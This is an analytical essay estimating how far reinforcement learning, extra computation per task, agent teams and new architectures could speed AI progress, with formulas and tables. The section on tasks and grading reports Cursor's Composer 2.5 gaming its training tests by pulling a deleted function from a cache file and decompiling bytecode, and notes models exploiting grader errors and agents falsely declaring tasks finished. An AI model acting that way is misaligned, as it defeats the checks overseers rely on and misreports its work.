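OpenAI's models improved quickly in 2024 and 2025, although its pretraining barely changed. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of gains came from training after pretraining. Whether reinforcement learning could do even more by June depends on how much further developers can scale it and how much each increase improves the models' capabilities.

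### How checkable tasks produced reasoning models

The Chinese developer DeepSeek described the method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a base model and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. In each training step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, putting its reasoning before the result. A program rewarded correct results and the required format. The training procedure then compared each answer with the whole group of answers to the same question:

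advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 have the right format. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The procedure makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, while limiting how much the model changes at once. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need new, harder tasks as a model improves.

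DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, which comes to about 5.3 million answers. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. DeepSeek had given this version no worked examples of reasoning. The model's answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. Part of the gain therefore came from more computation per question, which makes each answer more expensive.

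### Why the first gains came so fast

Reinforcement learning used very little compute at first. DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.66 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) to pretrain. The rest of its training, apart from extending how much text it could process at once, took only 5,000, or about 0.2 per cent as many, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that OpenAI's o1 likewise far outperformed GPT-4o without a lot more training compute. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains".

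Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, which quotes this remark, explained in May 2025 why such growth could not last. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, almost certainly meaning compute for reinforcement learning, and released it four months later. Tenfold growth every four months is 1,000-fold a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold. Reinforcement learning was thus gaining on the total by a factor of 250 a year, and the time it needs to catch up is

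years = ln(1 ÷ starting share) ÷ ln 250.

Reinforcement learning takes ten months to catch up with total compute from a starting share of 1 per cent, and five months from 10 per cent. After that, it can grow no faster than the total. Growth in the total has not sped up since. Epoch AI now estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

### The share in 2026

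The leading companies do not publish how they split their training compute, so the evidence comes mostly from others. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning compute rose to 3.75 per cent of pretraining compute for R1-Zero, the version trained without worked examples, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget above 10 per cent of the pretraining cost. Outsiders' estimates can be several times too high or too low. Epoch AI, for example, had put R1's reinforcement learning at about 20 per cent.

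Some developers have gone much further. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used as much compute as its pretraining. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, expanded reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training then used more compute than pretraining had. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost of reinforcement learning on its larger model at $2.6 million, about half of what V3's pretraining cost at DeepSeek's assumed rental price.

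Splitting compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning may not be the best use of it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small transformers on human chess games and then on chess puzzles with checkable solutions. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20 per cent for a model of 50 million parameters to 28 per cent for one of 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a much simpler mathematical system, in which the best share first rises with the budget and later falls. Pretraining gets the largest share in both studies. Neither result comes from a model close to the size of the leading ones, but they give developers little reason to let reinforcement learning displace pretraining.

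A reasonable guess is that the leading companies use between 10 and 50 per cent of their training compute for reinforcement learning. If so, they can make few or no further tenfold increases in it at almost no extra cost.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance grows during this stage. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solved:

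R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the success rate after C units of compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With a B of 1, the model has made 9 per cent of the possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50 per cent at C_mid, 91 per cent at ten times C_mid and 99 per cent at a hundred times. Progress is therefore rapid in the middle of the curve, but near the top even a tenfold increase in compute adds almost nothing.

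Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

Some design choices raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and a different formula for updating the model also raised it substantially. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also helped. The larger model outperformed the smaller one while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Other choices, such as how to average and normalise the rewards, mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. Running the chips that generate answers at the same time as the chips that update the model also saved a lot of compute.

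The ceiling of 0.61 applies to one model, one method and one collection of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general. A developer can start a new curve with a better base model or a new kind of task. This may be why Amodei reported on the Dwarkesh Podcast that gains were log-linear on a wide variety of tasks, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar improvement. The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and a series of new curves could keep the overall trend straight for longer.

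### The price of each gain

Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), estimated the slope of that line from OpenAI's published charts. On AIME, using 100 times as much computation per question raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord combined this with an outside estimate that 1,000 times as much computation per question is worth about 100 times as much pretraining. Together, these estimates imply that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining takes about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning has to grow as the cube of the increase in pretraining.

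Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning also adds proportionally more to total training compute as reinforcement learning grows. When reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. When the two are equal, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold rise.

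Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that this evidence is thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Methods have probably improved since then, because OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost. Epoch AI notes that the best recipe in Khatri and colleagues' study had more than twice the slope of a common older method, though at a much smaller scale.

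A rough check favours Ord's figure for the early models. By the cube rule, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 2.15, or 3.7 months of ordinary progress. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, o3 scored 4.4 points above o1. Reasoning models have gained an average of 14 points a year, so this is 3.8 months of progress. But the uncertainty in the two scores is nearly as large as the gain, and o3 may have had other improvements.

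The table applies both slopes to the next six months. The middle rows assume that a developer concentrates its chips on the eightfold larger run described earlier and uses the entire run for reinforcement learning on a base model it already has.

| Increase in reinforcement learning compute | Where it would come from | Ordinary progress, Ord's slope | Ordinary progress, twice that slope |
|---|---|---|---|
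| 2-fold | Six months of hardware growth | 1 month | 2 months |
| 16-fold | The eightfold run, if the share is now 50% | 4 months | 9 months |
| 40-fold | The eightfold run, if the share is now 20% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 80-fold | The eightfold run, if the share is now 10% | 7 months | 14 months |
| 1,000-fold | A year at the pace of o1 to o3 | 11 months | 22 months |

Three years of progress from reinforcement learning alone would take a 5-billion-fold increase in compute on Ord's slope and a 72,000-fold increase on the steeper slope. A developer also can't add these months to the gains from a larger pretraining run, because both calculations count the same chips.

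### A leap that forecasters expected in 2025

The year 2025 was one good test of whether rapidly expanding reinforcement learning produces a leap. At the start of the year, Greenblatt saw reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, from much more reinforcement learning and from large training runs finally working well. With progress that fast, models might have reached a 50 per cent time horizon of eight hours by August.

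GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, which was 1.8 doublings short, or about eight months at that year's pace. Greenblatt's review in August put the doubling time at 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. Progress had been about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump. Even this speed-up could have been a one-off gain from o3, followed by a return to the old pace.

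Reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3, and Ord infers from the models' token use that it grew about tenfold again for GPT-5. The total increase was about a hundredfold in eight months, but the acceleration factor over that period was only about 1.5. None of the increases in the table that a developer could achieve by June is as large.

Greenblatt then erred in the other direction, expecting doublings about every 170 days for the next two years, whereas METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so models probably passed the eight-hour mark about half a year after the date in the original scenario. The faster trend lasted, but models reached the mark through a series of releases.

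### Better base models

The best argument for larger gains in 2027 is that reinforcement learning now has better models to start from. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, a lower pretraining loss predicted better play after reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster during it. The same pattern appeared in a mathematics model with a billion parameters. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) reports part of this pattern in a commercial product from Cursor, where lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of later reinforcement learning.

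OpenAI's sharp fall in loss during 2026 could therefore lead to further gains once its reinforcement learning catches up. But the chess models' rate of improvement rose with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. A run eight times larger, with 2.8 times the tokens, would get slightly less than half the boost from a tenfold increase in tokens. This makes steady acceleration more likely than a sudden jump.

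Judging by the chess models, more reinforcement learning should mainly make a model's first attempts more reliable. It made the chess models much more likely to solve a puzzle at the first attempt, but for the larger ones it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. On hard puzzles, it made some correct moves that the model had almost never played before more likely, but it did the same for some wrong moves. More reliable first attempts are still valuable in long tasks.

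### Tasks, time and grading

More compute helps only if developers have suitable tasks to train on. Cursor's model began to get most of its training problems right, so Cursor chose and created harder ones during the run. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. Cursor also uses earlier models to set up the environments in which later ones train. Such automation makes a shortage of programming tasks less likely to stop progress by June.

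It also creates more opportunities to cheat. Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Rewarding such answers trains a model to find shortcuts, so developers have to keep checking what their tests measure.

Long tasks provide less information per hour of computation. An attempt may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and end in a single score, which makes it hard to tell which decision mattered. Cursor addresses this by inserting a short hint where the model made a mistake, then training the model to act without the hint as it would have with it.

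Waiting for attempts to finish is harder to avoid. If every attempt takes eight hours and each training step must follow the last, 26 weeks allow 546 steps, about a twentieth of the number DeepSeek used. Khatri and colleagues' recipe lets training run up to eight steps ahead of the model writing answers, which would raise the limit to roughly 4,400. The MiMo developers interrupt long attempts and resume them in the next round to keep their chips busy. These methods make eight-hour attempts practical, but attempts lasting weeks would still allow very few steps.

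Gains are least certain in work that a computer cannot easily score. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to grade reasoning because models learn to exploit the graders' errors. It did use them for general conversation, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since longer use could lead to the same problem. By October 2026 graders had a larger role. MiMo's developers spent 12.7 per cent of their reinforcement learning budget on agents that judge a solution's quality beyond whether it passes its tests.

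Khatri and colleagues measured success mainly on problems like those in training, and did not establish how far the gains carry over to other work. METR's November tests offer some evidence on this. Newer models were better at designing AI evaluations, but still produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Training directly on such work would be slow. If it takes three months to find out whether a research decision was right, a model can learn from at most two rounds of results before June.

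## Estimating what more computation per task can add

Developers can improve a finished model's results within days by having it reason for longer, attempt a task repeatedly or work as a team of agents. But they pay for this extra computation every time the model does a task, whereas they pay for training only once.

### Longer reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can use each step as input for the next, so more tokens let it break up a problem, find a mistake and start again. An agent can also use the extra tokens to act, for example by running a program and reading the error message.

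In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its answers to school competition mathematics questions. Its accuracy kept rising beyond the four revisions used in training, although revising also turned about 38 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones. Revision worked best on easy questions, where the first answer was often nearly right, while hard questions also needed some fresh attempts. By adjusting the mix to the difficulty, the researchers matched the accuracy of plain repeated attempts with as little as a quarter of the computation. On questions the model could sometimes answer, extra computation could make it more accurate than a model 14 times as large. It helped very little on the hardest questions, where more pretraining was a better use of computation.

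Today's models can use far larger token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, though the test used only 12 of its problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. But on HealthBench, which tests medical advice, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points.

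Where the curve flattens also depends on the model. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of long tasks on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5 per cent of tasks perfectly within 100 steps and 76.5 per cent within 200. Even with unlimited steps, it would have reached 86 per cent at most. Weaker models running on local hardware gained almost nothing when the limit rose from 15 steps to 100, according to *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026). They stopped before reaching the limit, wrongly declaring that they had finished.

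Too much reasoning can make results worse. One web agent in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) succeeded on 24.3 per cent of tasks with a reasoning limit of 256 tokens, 32.5 per cent with 8,192 and about 26 per cent with 16,384. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests very long software projects, the attempts that used the most tokens passed slightly less often than attempts at the same tasks that used the fewest. This is weaker evidence that extra reasoning does harm, because agents that are struggling with a task tend to keep going for longer.

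### Many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 460.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated attempts help in practice. A DeepSeek model attempted 300 real programming issues from SWE-bench Lite, and an issue counted as solved if any attempt passed its tests. Each attempt cost $0.0072 at the prices of the time, which gives the following costs:

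| Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Cost for all 300 issues | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | $2.16 | $0.05 |
| 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| 250 | 56% | $540 | $3.21 |

Five attempts by this cheap model solved more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost. But increasing the number of attempts from five to 250 solved only about 79 more issues, at a cost of $6.70 per additional issue.

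Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, c, often follows

c ≈ exp(a × k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. With a = −1.84 and b = −0.21, the curve passes through the first and last rows of the table and predicts 27 per cent for five attempts, close to the actual figure. It also predicts that 2,500 attempts would solve about 70 per cent, for $5,400.

### Why each gain costs so much

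In many such experiments, each tenfold increase in computation adds a similar number of percentage points until the score nears its ceiling, probably because problems vary enormously in difficulty. Suppose a model solves a third of the problems once in ten attempts, a third once in 100 and a third once in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts then makes the model likely to solve problems in the next group.

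Similarly, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows as the time a skilled person needs raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions, so each increase in the token budget lets an agent finish some longer tasks.

A developer that spends enough can therefore demonstrate a capability years before it would otherwise become affordable. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. OpenAI's o3 scored 88 per cent at its most expensive setting, which cost about $3,000 a puzzle, although an untrained person would do one for $3. If costs fall fourfold a year, o3's cost would take about five years to reach the human price. Epoch AI has since estimated that the cost of a given level of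 capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to between three and just over four years.

### Why selection needs a reliable check

Making many attempts at a task helps only if there is a way to pick out a correct one. Brown and colleagues also tested a small Llama model on mathematics problems. Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. When the researchers chose an answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent at best. Majority voting cannot pick out a correct answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts if a wrong answer appears more often.

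An imperfect check causes a similar problem. If a fraction p of attempts is correct and the check accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f),

assuming that it accepts every correct answer. When p is 0.1 per cent and f is 1 per cent, 10,000 attempts produce about 10 correct answers and 100 wrong ones that pass. Only 9 per cent of the accepted answers are correct, and more attempts do not improve that share. Harder problems have a lower p, so they need a stricter check.

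When the check on solutions is weak, more search can also turn up bad solutions that score well. When Snell and colleagues used a scoring model to guide each step of a solution, more search made results on easy questions worse. Some of the solutions selected this way ended in repetitive filler, and others were only one or two steps long.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps models to learn whether their answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeated answers added 25.2 points when they were told after each one whether it was correct, and 9.3 points when they were not. Even the lower figure is generous, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submitted answer was right, while a user who doesn't know the answer would have to choose among them.

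Formal proofs are close to ideal because a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step. Software tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. For a business plan or a research direction, there may be no quick check.

### Teams of agents

Agents in a team can divide up a problem, pursue different approaches and build on each other's findings. How much faster they finish depends on how much of the work has to happen in order. If that share is s, then n agents can be at most

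1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one. With a share of 5 per cent, 100 agents are 17 times as fast and 10,000 agents are 20 times as fast. The last 9,900 agents would barely help unless the task needed a wide search.

Agents also duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that built the same feature from the same starting point and got the same score. In another run, agents repeatedly declared their programs optimal and stopped. Restarting them didn't help because they resumed the conversation in which they had decided to stop. Long sessions improved faster than independent attempts at first but later fell behind, so several shorter sessions could make better use of the same budget.

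The best way to divide computation between runs varies, however. *Infrathon* (2026) had agents speed up the software that runs AI models, and compared one long run with two or four shorter ones using the same GPU time. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons. OpenAI's Astra did better with long runs on all six tasks, while Claude did better with shorter runs on three.

### The Navier–Stokes run

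The most spectacular use of an agent team so far was OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had around 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. That is up to

10,000 × 88 ÷ 8,766 ≈ 100 agent-years,

or about 440 years of ordinary working hours. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because OpenAI moved agents to the problem during the run.

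The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion across all the problems they tried. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives mentioned "millions of dollars", which is consistent with this estimate.

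A large developer could afford a few hundred such runs in six months. If it spent nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute, as Anthropic recently did, a tenth of its six-month spending would be about $2 billion, enough for about 300 runs at $6.5 million each. A team of 10,000 agents working continuously could complete about 50 runs of 88 hours in that time, so 300 runs would take six teams. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, because public prices include a profit and OpenAI's internal model may cost more to run.

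Solving 300 problems of that difficulty would transform parts of mathematics. But it would be little evidence of how well AI does the millions of everyday tasks that get a tiny fraction of the computation, or work that nobody can check as rigorously as a proof. A few hundred runs could have a wider effect if one produced a better way to train models, although testing it would take experiments and chips.

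The result is also weak evidence that existing models could suddenly do far more with extra computation, because OpenAI used a new model. This model had been in training since 28 August, and OpenAI described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version during the run. It did not report how Astra would have done with the same resources.

The run also relied on more than computation. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents to Navier–Stokes once it looked promising, and had its coding tool Codex collect each group's best ideas to share with the others. OpenAI also could not rule out that data from two outside mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

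A cheaper result from the same effort may be more informative. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. That is about 0.6 agent-years, which would have cost around $37,000 at the same writing rate and price. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, had raised the question of whether a $100,000 query might solve open research problems that a $100 query could not. In mathematics, the answer now seems to be yes, at least with a strong enough model.

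### How much past progress came from longer reasoning

If recent AI progress came mainly from spending more on each answer, it would slow once answers became too expensive. Ord argued that it did come mainly from this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published in October 2025. Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model it was probably based on. On difficult competition problems, the new model scored 6 percentage points higher with answers of the same length. Reasoning for up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82 per cent of the total gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63 per cent of the gain on a set of advanced science questions and 92 per cent on a mock version of the AIME competition.

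In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin withdrew an earlier suggestion that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from using more computation per task. The reason was that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had analysed METR's data and found that models were completing much longer tasks, but that the cost of a successful attempt had stayed at around 3 per cent of what a person would cost.

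The two findings are compatible. Ord measured the effect of longer reasoning on the same questions. Redwood Research compared tasks of different lengths, and longer tasks take more work from people too. Longer reasoning was probably essential to progress in 2024 and 2025, but AI did not become more expensive relative to the people who could do the same tasks. Both analyses are narrow, since Ord's rests on one pair of models and Redwood Research's on one set of mostly software tasks.

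*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, while the price of reaching any given score fell very quickly.

The 3 per cent figure also implies that a developer could spend about 30 times as much on a task before AI cost as much as a person. Wiblin calls this a one-off opportunity, after which progress would return to its earlier trend.

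### What it could add by June

AISI's cybersecurity tests give a rough idea of how much that room is worth. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the 80 per cent time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. A 20-fold increase in computation thus made the horizon seven times as long. If the same relationship held for other increases,

horizon ∝ (computation per task)^0.65,

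because ln 7 ÷ ln 20 = 0.65. The table converts this into progress at METR's current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. The last column starts from 3 per cent of a person's cost and ignores falling prices.

| Increase in computation per task | Increase in horizon | Ordinary progress | Cost compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.5 months | 6% |
| 20-fold | 7-fold | 10 months | 60% |
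| 30-fold | 9-fold | 11 months | 90% |
| 1,000-fold | 89-fold | 23 months | 30 times |
| 43,000-fold | 1,024-fold | 36 months | 1,300 times |

Only the 20-fold row is a measurement. Cybersecurity is also unusually well suited to using more computation per task, because agents can test whether an attack works. The gain would be close to zero for medical advice. METR's tests may already allow more computation than AISI's lower limit, in which case METR's figures already include some of the gain.

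A developer's capacity to run agents grows about 2.1-fold in six months, so it could provide the gain in the first row to all its users. If it gave every task 30 times as much computation, even then it could run only 7 per cent as many tasks as now. A year's worth of extra progress is therefore realistic only for a small number of important tasks.

Better models will probably gain more from extra computation per task. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon trend was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget than with the smaller one. Older models also gained less from higher limits in AISI's earlier tests. Evaluators could therefore miss part of an acceleration if they stop tests too early, or mistake the effect of a larger budget for a better model if they raise the limit between two models.

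### Turning extra computation into training data

Extra computation can have a lasting effect if the developer uses the results for training. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 2 per cent of attempts. With 200 attempts at each problem and a reliable way to check the answers, the developer would get at least one correct solution for 98 per cent of the problems. It could then train a new model on those solutions. If the new model succeeded half the time, it would need two attempts on average instead of 50, and the developer could use the computation this freed on harder problems. Snell and colleagues saw this as a possible route to models that improve themselves with less human supervision.

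Developers already do this, and it is one reason prices fall so fast. Epoch AI found that scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 but only 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle, so benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement.

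The method works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia family of models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of programming problems, and the models solved none, which would leave a developer with no solutions to train on. The method also overlaps heavily with reinforcement learning, so adding the gains from both would count some of them twice. Since developers have used model-written solutions throughout the recent period of fast progress, the baseline rate already includes much of the benefit. To add to a leap by June, the cycle of generating, checking and training would have to run faster than before, or start working in fields where answers have so far been too hard to check.

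## Judging whether a new architecture could supply the jump

Almost all leading language models are transformers, and the gains estimated so far would come from training or running them with more computation. A new architecture could instead achieve more with each operation. Three years of progress by June would require roughly 500-fold extra growth in effective compute, and the new architecture would have to supply most of it.

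### Constant gains and steeper curves

A new architecture can cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by the same factor at every scale. It can also make the loss fall faster as compute grows, so its advantage grows with scale. Or it can give models an ability that no amount of scaling gives a transformer, such as learning permanently from their own work.

Small experiments can easily confuse a constant gain with a steeper curve. Suppose that a transformer's reducible loss falls as C^(−a), that a new design's falls as C^(−b), and that the two perform equally well at a compute of C₀. To match the new design at a larger compute C, a transformer would need

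(C/C₀)^(b/a − 1)

times as much. The table compares three imaginary designs with a transformer. The two with larger exponents break even with it at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Constant threefold gain | Exponent 10% larger | Exponent 39% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 3 | 1.6 | 6 |
| 10²³ | 3 | 3.2 | 87 |
| 10²⁷ | 3 | 7.9 | 3,100 |

A researcher testing at 10¹⁸ FLOP would pick the design with the constant gain and discard the other two. That would be the worst choice at 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the estimated size of the Mythos Preview run. A design that matches the transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP needs a scaling exponent about 30 per cent larger than the transformer's to be worth a 500-fold increase in compute at 10²⁷ FLOP.

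Gains can also disappear as compute grows. Suppose a new design trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP matches a transformer trained with five times as much compute, but its scaling exponent is 10 per cent smaller. Its advantage is gone by 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 10²⁷ it needs 1.6 times as much compute as a transformer. The gain from filtering training data may disappear in the same way. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which found that filtering helps at small scale, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

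### What the transformer was worth

Before the transformer, the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers with up to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve of loss against training compute, C, for each. Reducible loss fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and as C^(−0.093) for the transformer, an exponent 39 per cent larger in magnitude.

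The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Extrapolating these results to larger amounts of compute gives a 77-fold saving at 2017 levels and a 352-fold saving at 2023 levels.

Gundlach and colleagues found no other change like it. They also built a "retro" transformer without four later improvements, and its curve was almost parallel to the modern transformer's. The gains from small improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM, gave a predicted saving of 21.7-fold, but making the changes together saved only 7.9-fold.

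The largest later change to the transformer's design is probably the mixture of experts. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters without using more computation per token. Gundlach and colleagues credited it with a twofold gain at every scale, but Forethought points to two studies that found larger gains that grew with scale. The table converts the main estimates into the time ordinary progress would take to produce the same gains, assuming effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

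| Change | Compute multiplier | Ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, at 2023 compute | 352 | 28 months |
| LSTM to transformer, at 2017 compute | 77 | 21 months |
| Mixture of experts, higher estimate (at 10²⁰ FLOP) | 20 | 14 months |
| Mixture of experts, lower estimate (at 10²² FLOP) | 7 | 9 months |
| Better split between model size and text, at 2023 compute | 3.7 | 6 months |
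| Public model recipes, 2019 to 2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.7 | 6 months |

The last row, from Patel and Han, covers six years of published changes to architecture and training methods. Leading models already use everything in the table, so a new design would have to improve on all of it.

The figures for the transformer measure how much less compute it would need to match an LSTM trained on a given budget. Effective compute measures how much more compute the old design would need to match the new one, and this factor is larger because an LSTM improves more slowly as compute grows. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 220 times the compute to match a transformer trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP, and about 3,200 times to match one trained with 10²². By this measure, the transformer is the only architectural change on record large enough for a three-year leap.

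These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. In Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity test, changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moved their estimate of all algorithmic gains up to 2023 from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent far longer tuning transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

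The size of the required leap is also uncertain. The Epoch AI article gives a guess that better methods and data together cut the compute needed about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the tenfold rate, three years of ordinary progress is a bigger target, and the missing factor rises from 500 to about 10,000.

### Hybrids of attention and fixed memory

Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. State-space models and linear attention instead update a fixed-size memory with each token, much as an LSTM does, except that they can be trained in parallel. Their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But a fixed-size memory loses details, which makes it hard to copy or look up something from much earlier in the text.

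Purely recurrent designs such as Mamba have stayed below 15 billion parameters, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). Hybrids, which keep full attention in a minority of layers, have grown much larger.

The best controlled test comes from Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in an existing 7-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent layers and trained the result on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched the original's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, a 1.5-fold gain equivalent to about two months of ordinary progress. It was also much better with long documents. On a test with 64,000 tokens of input, its best version scored 85 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the transformer.

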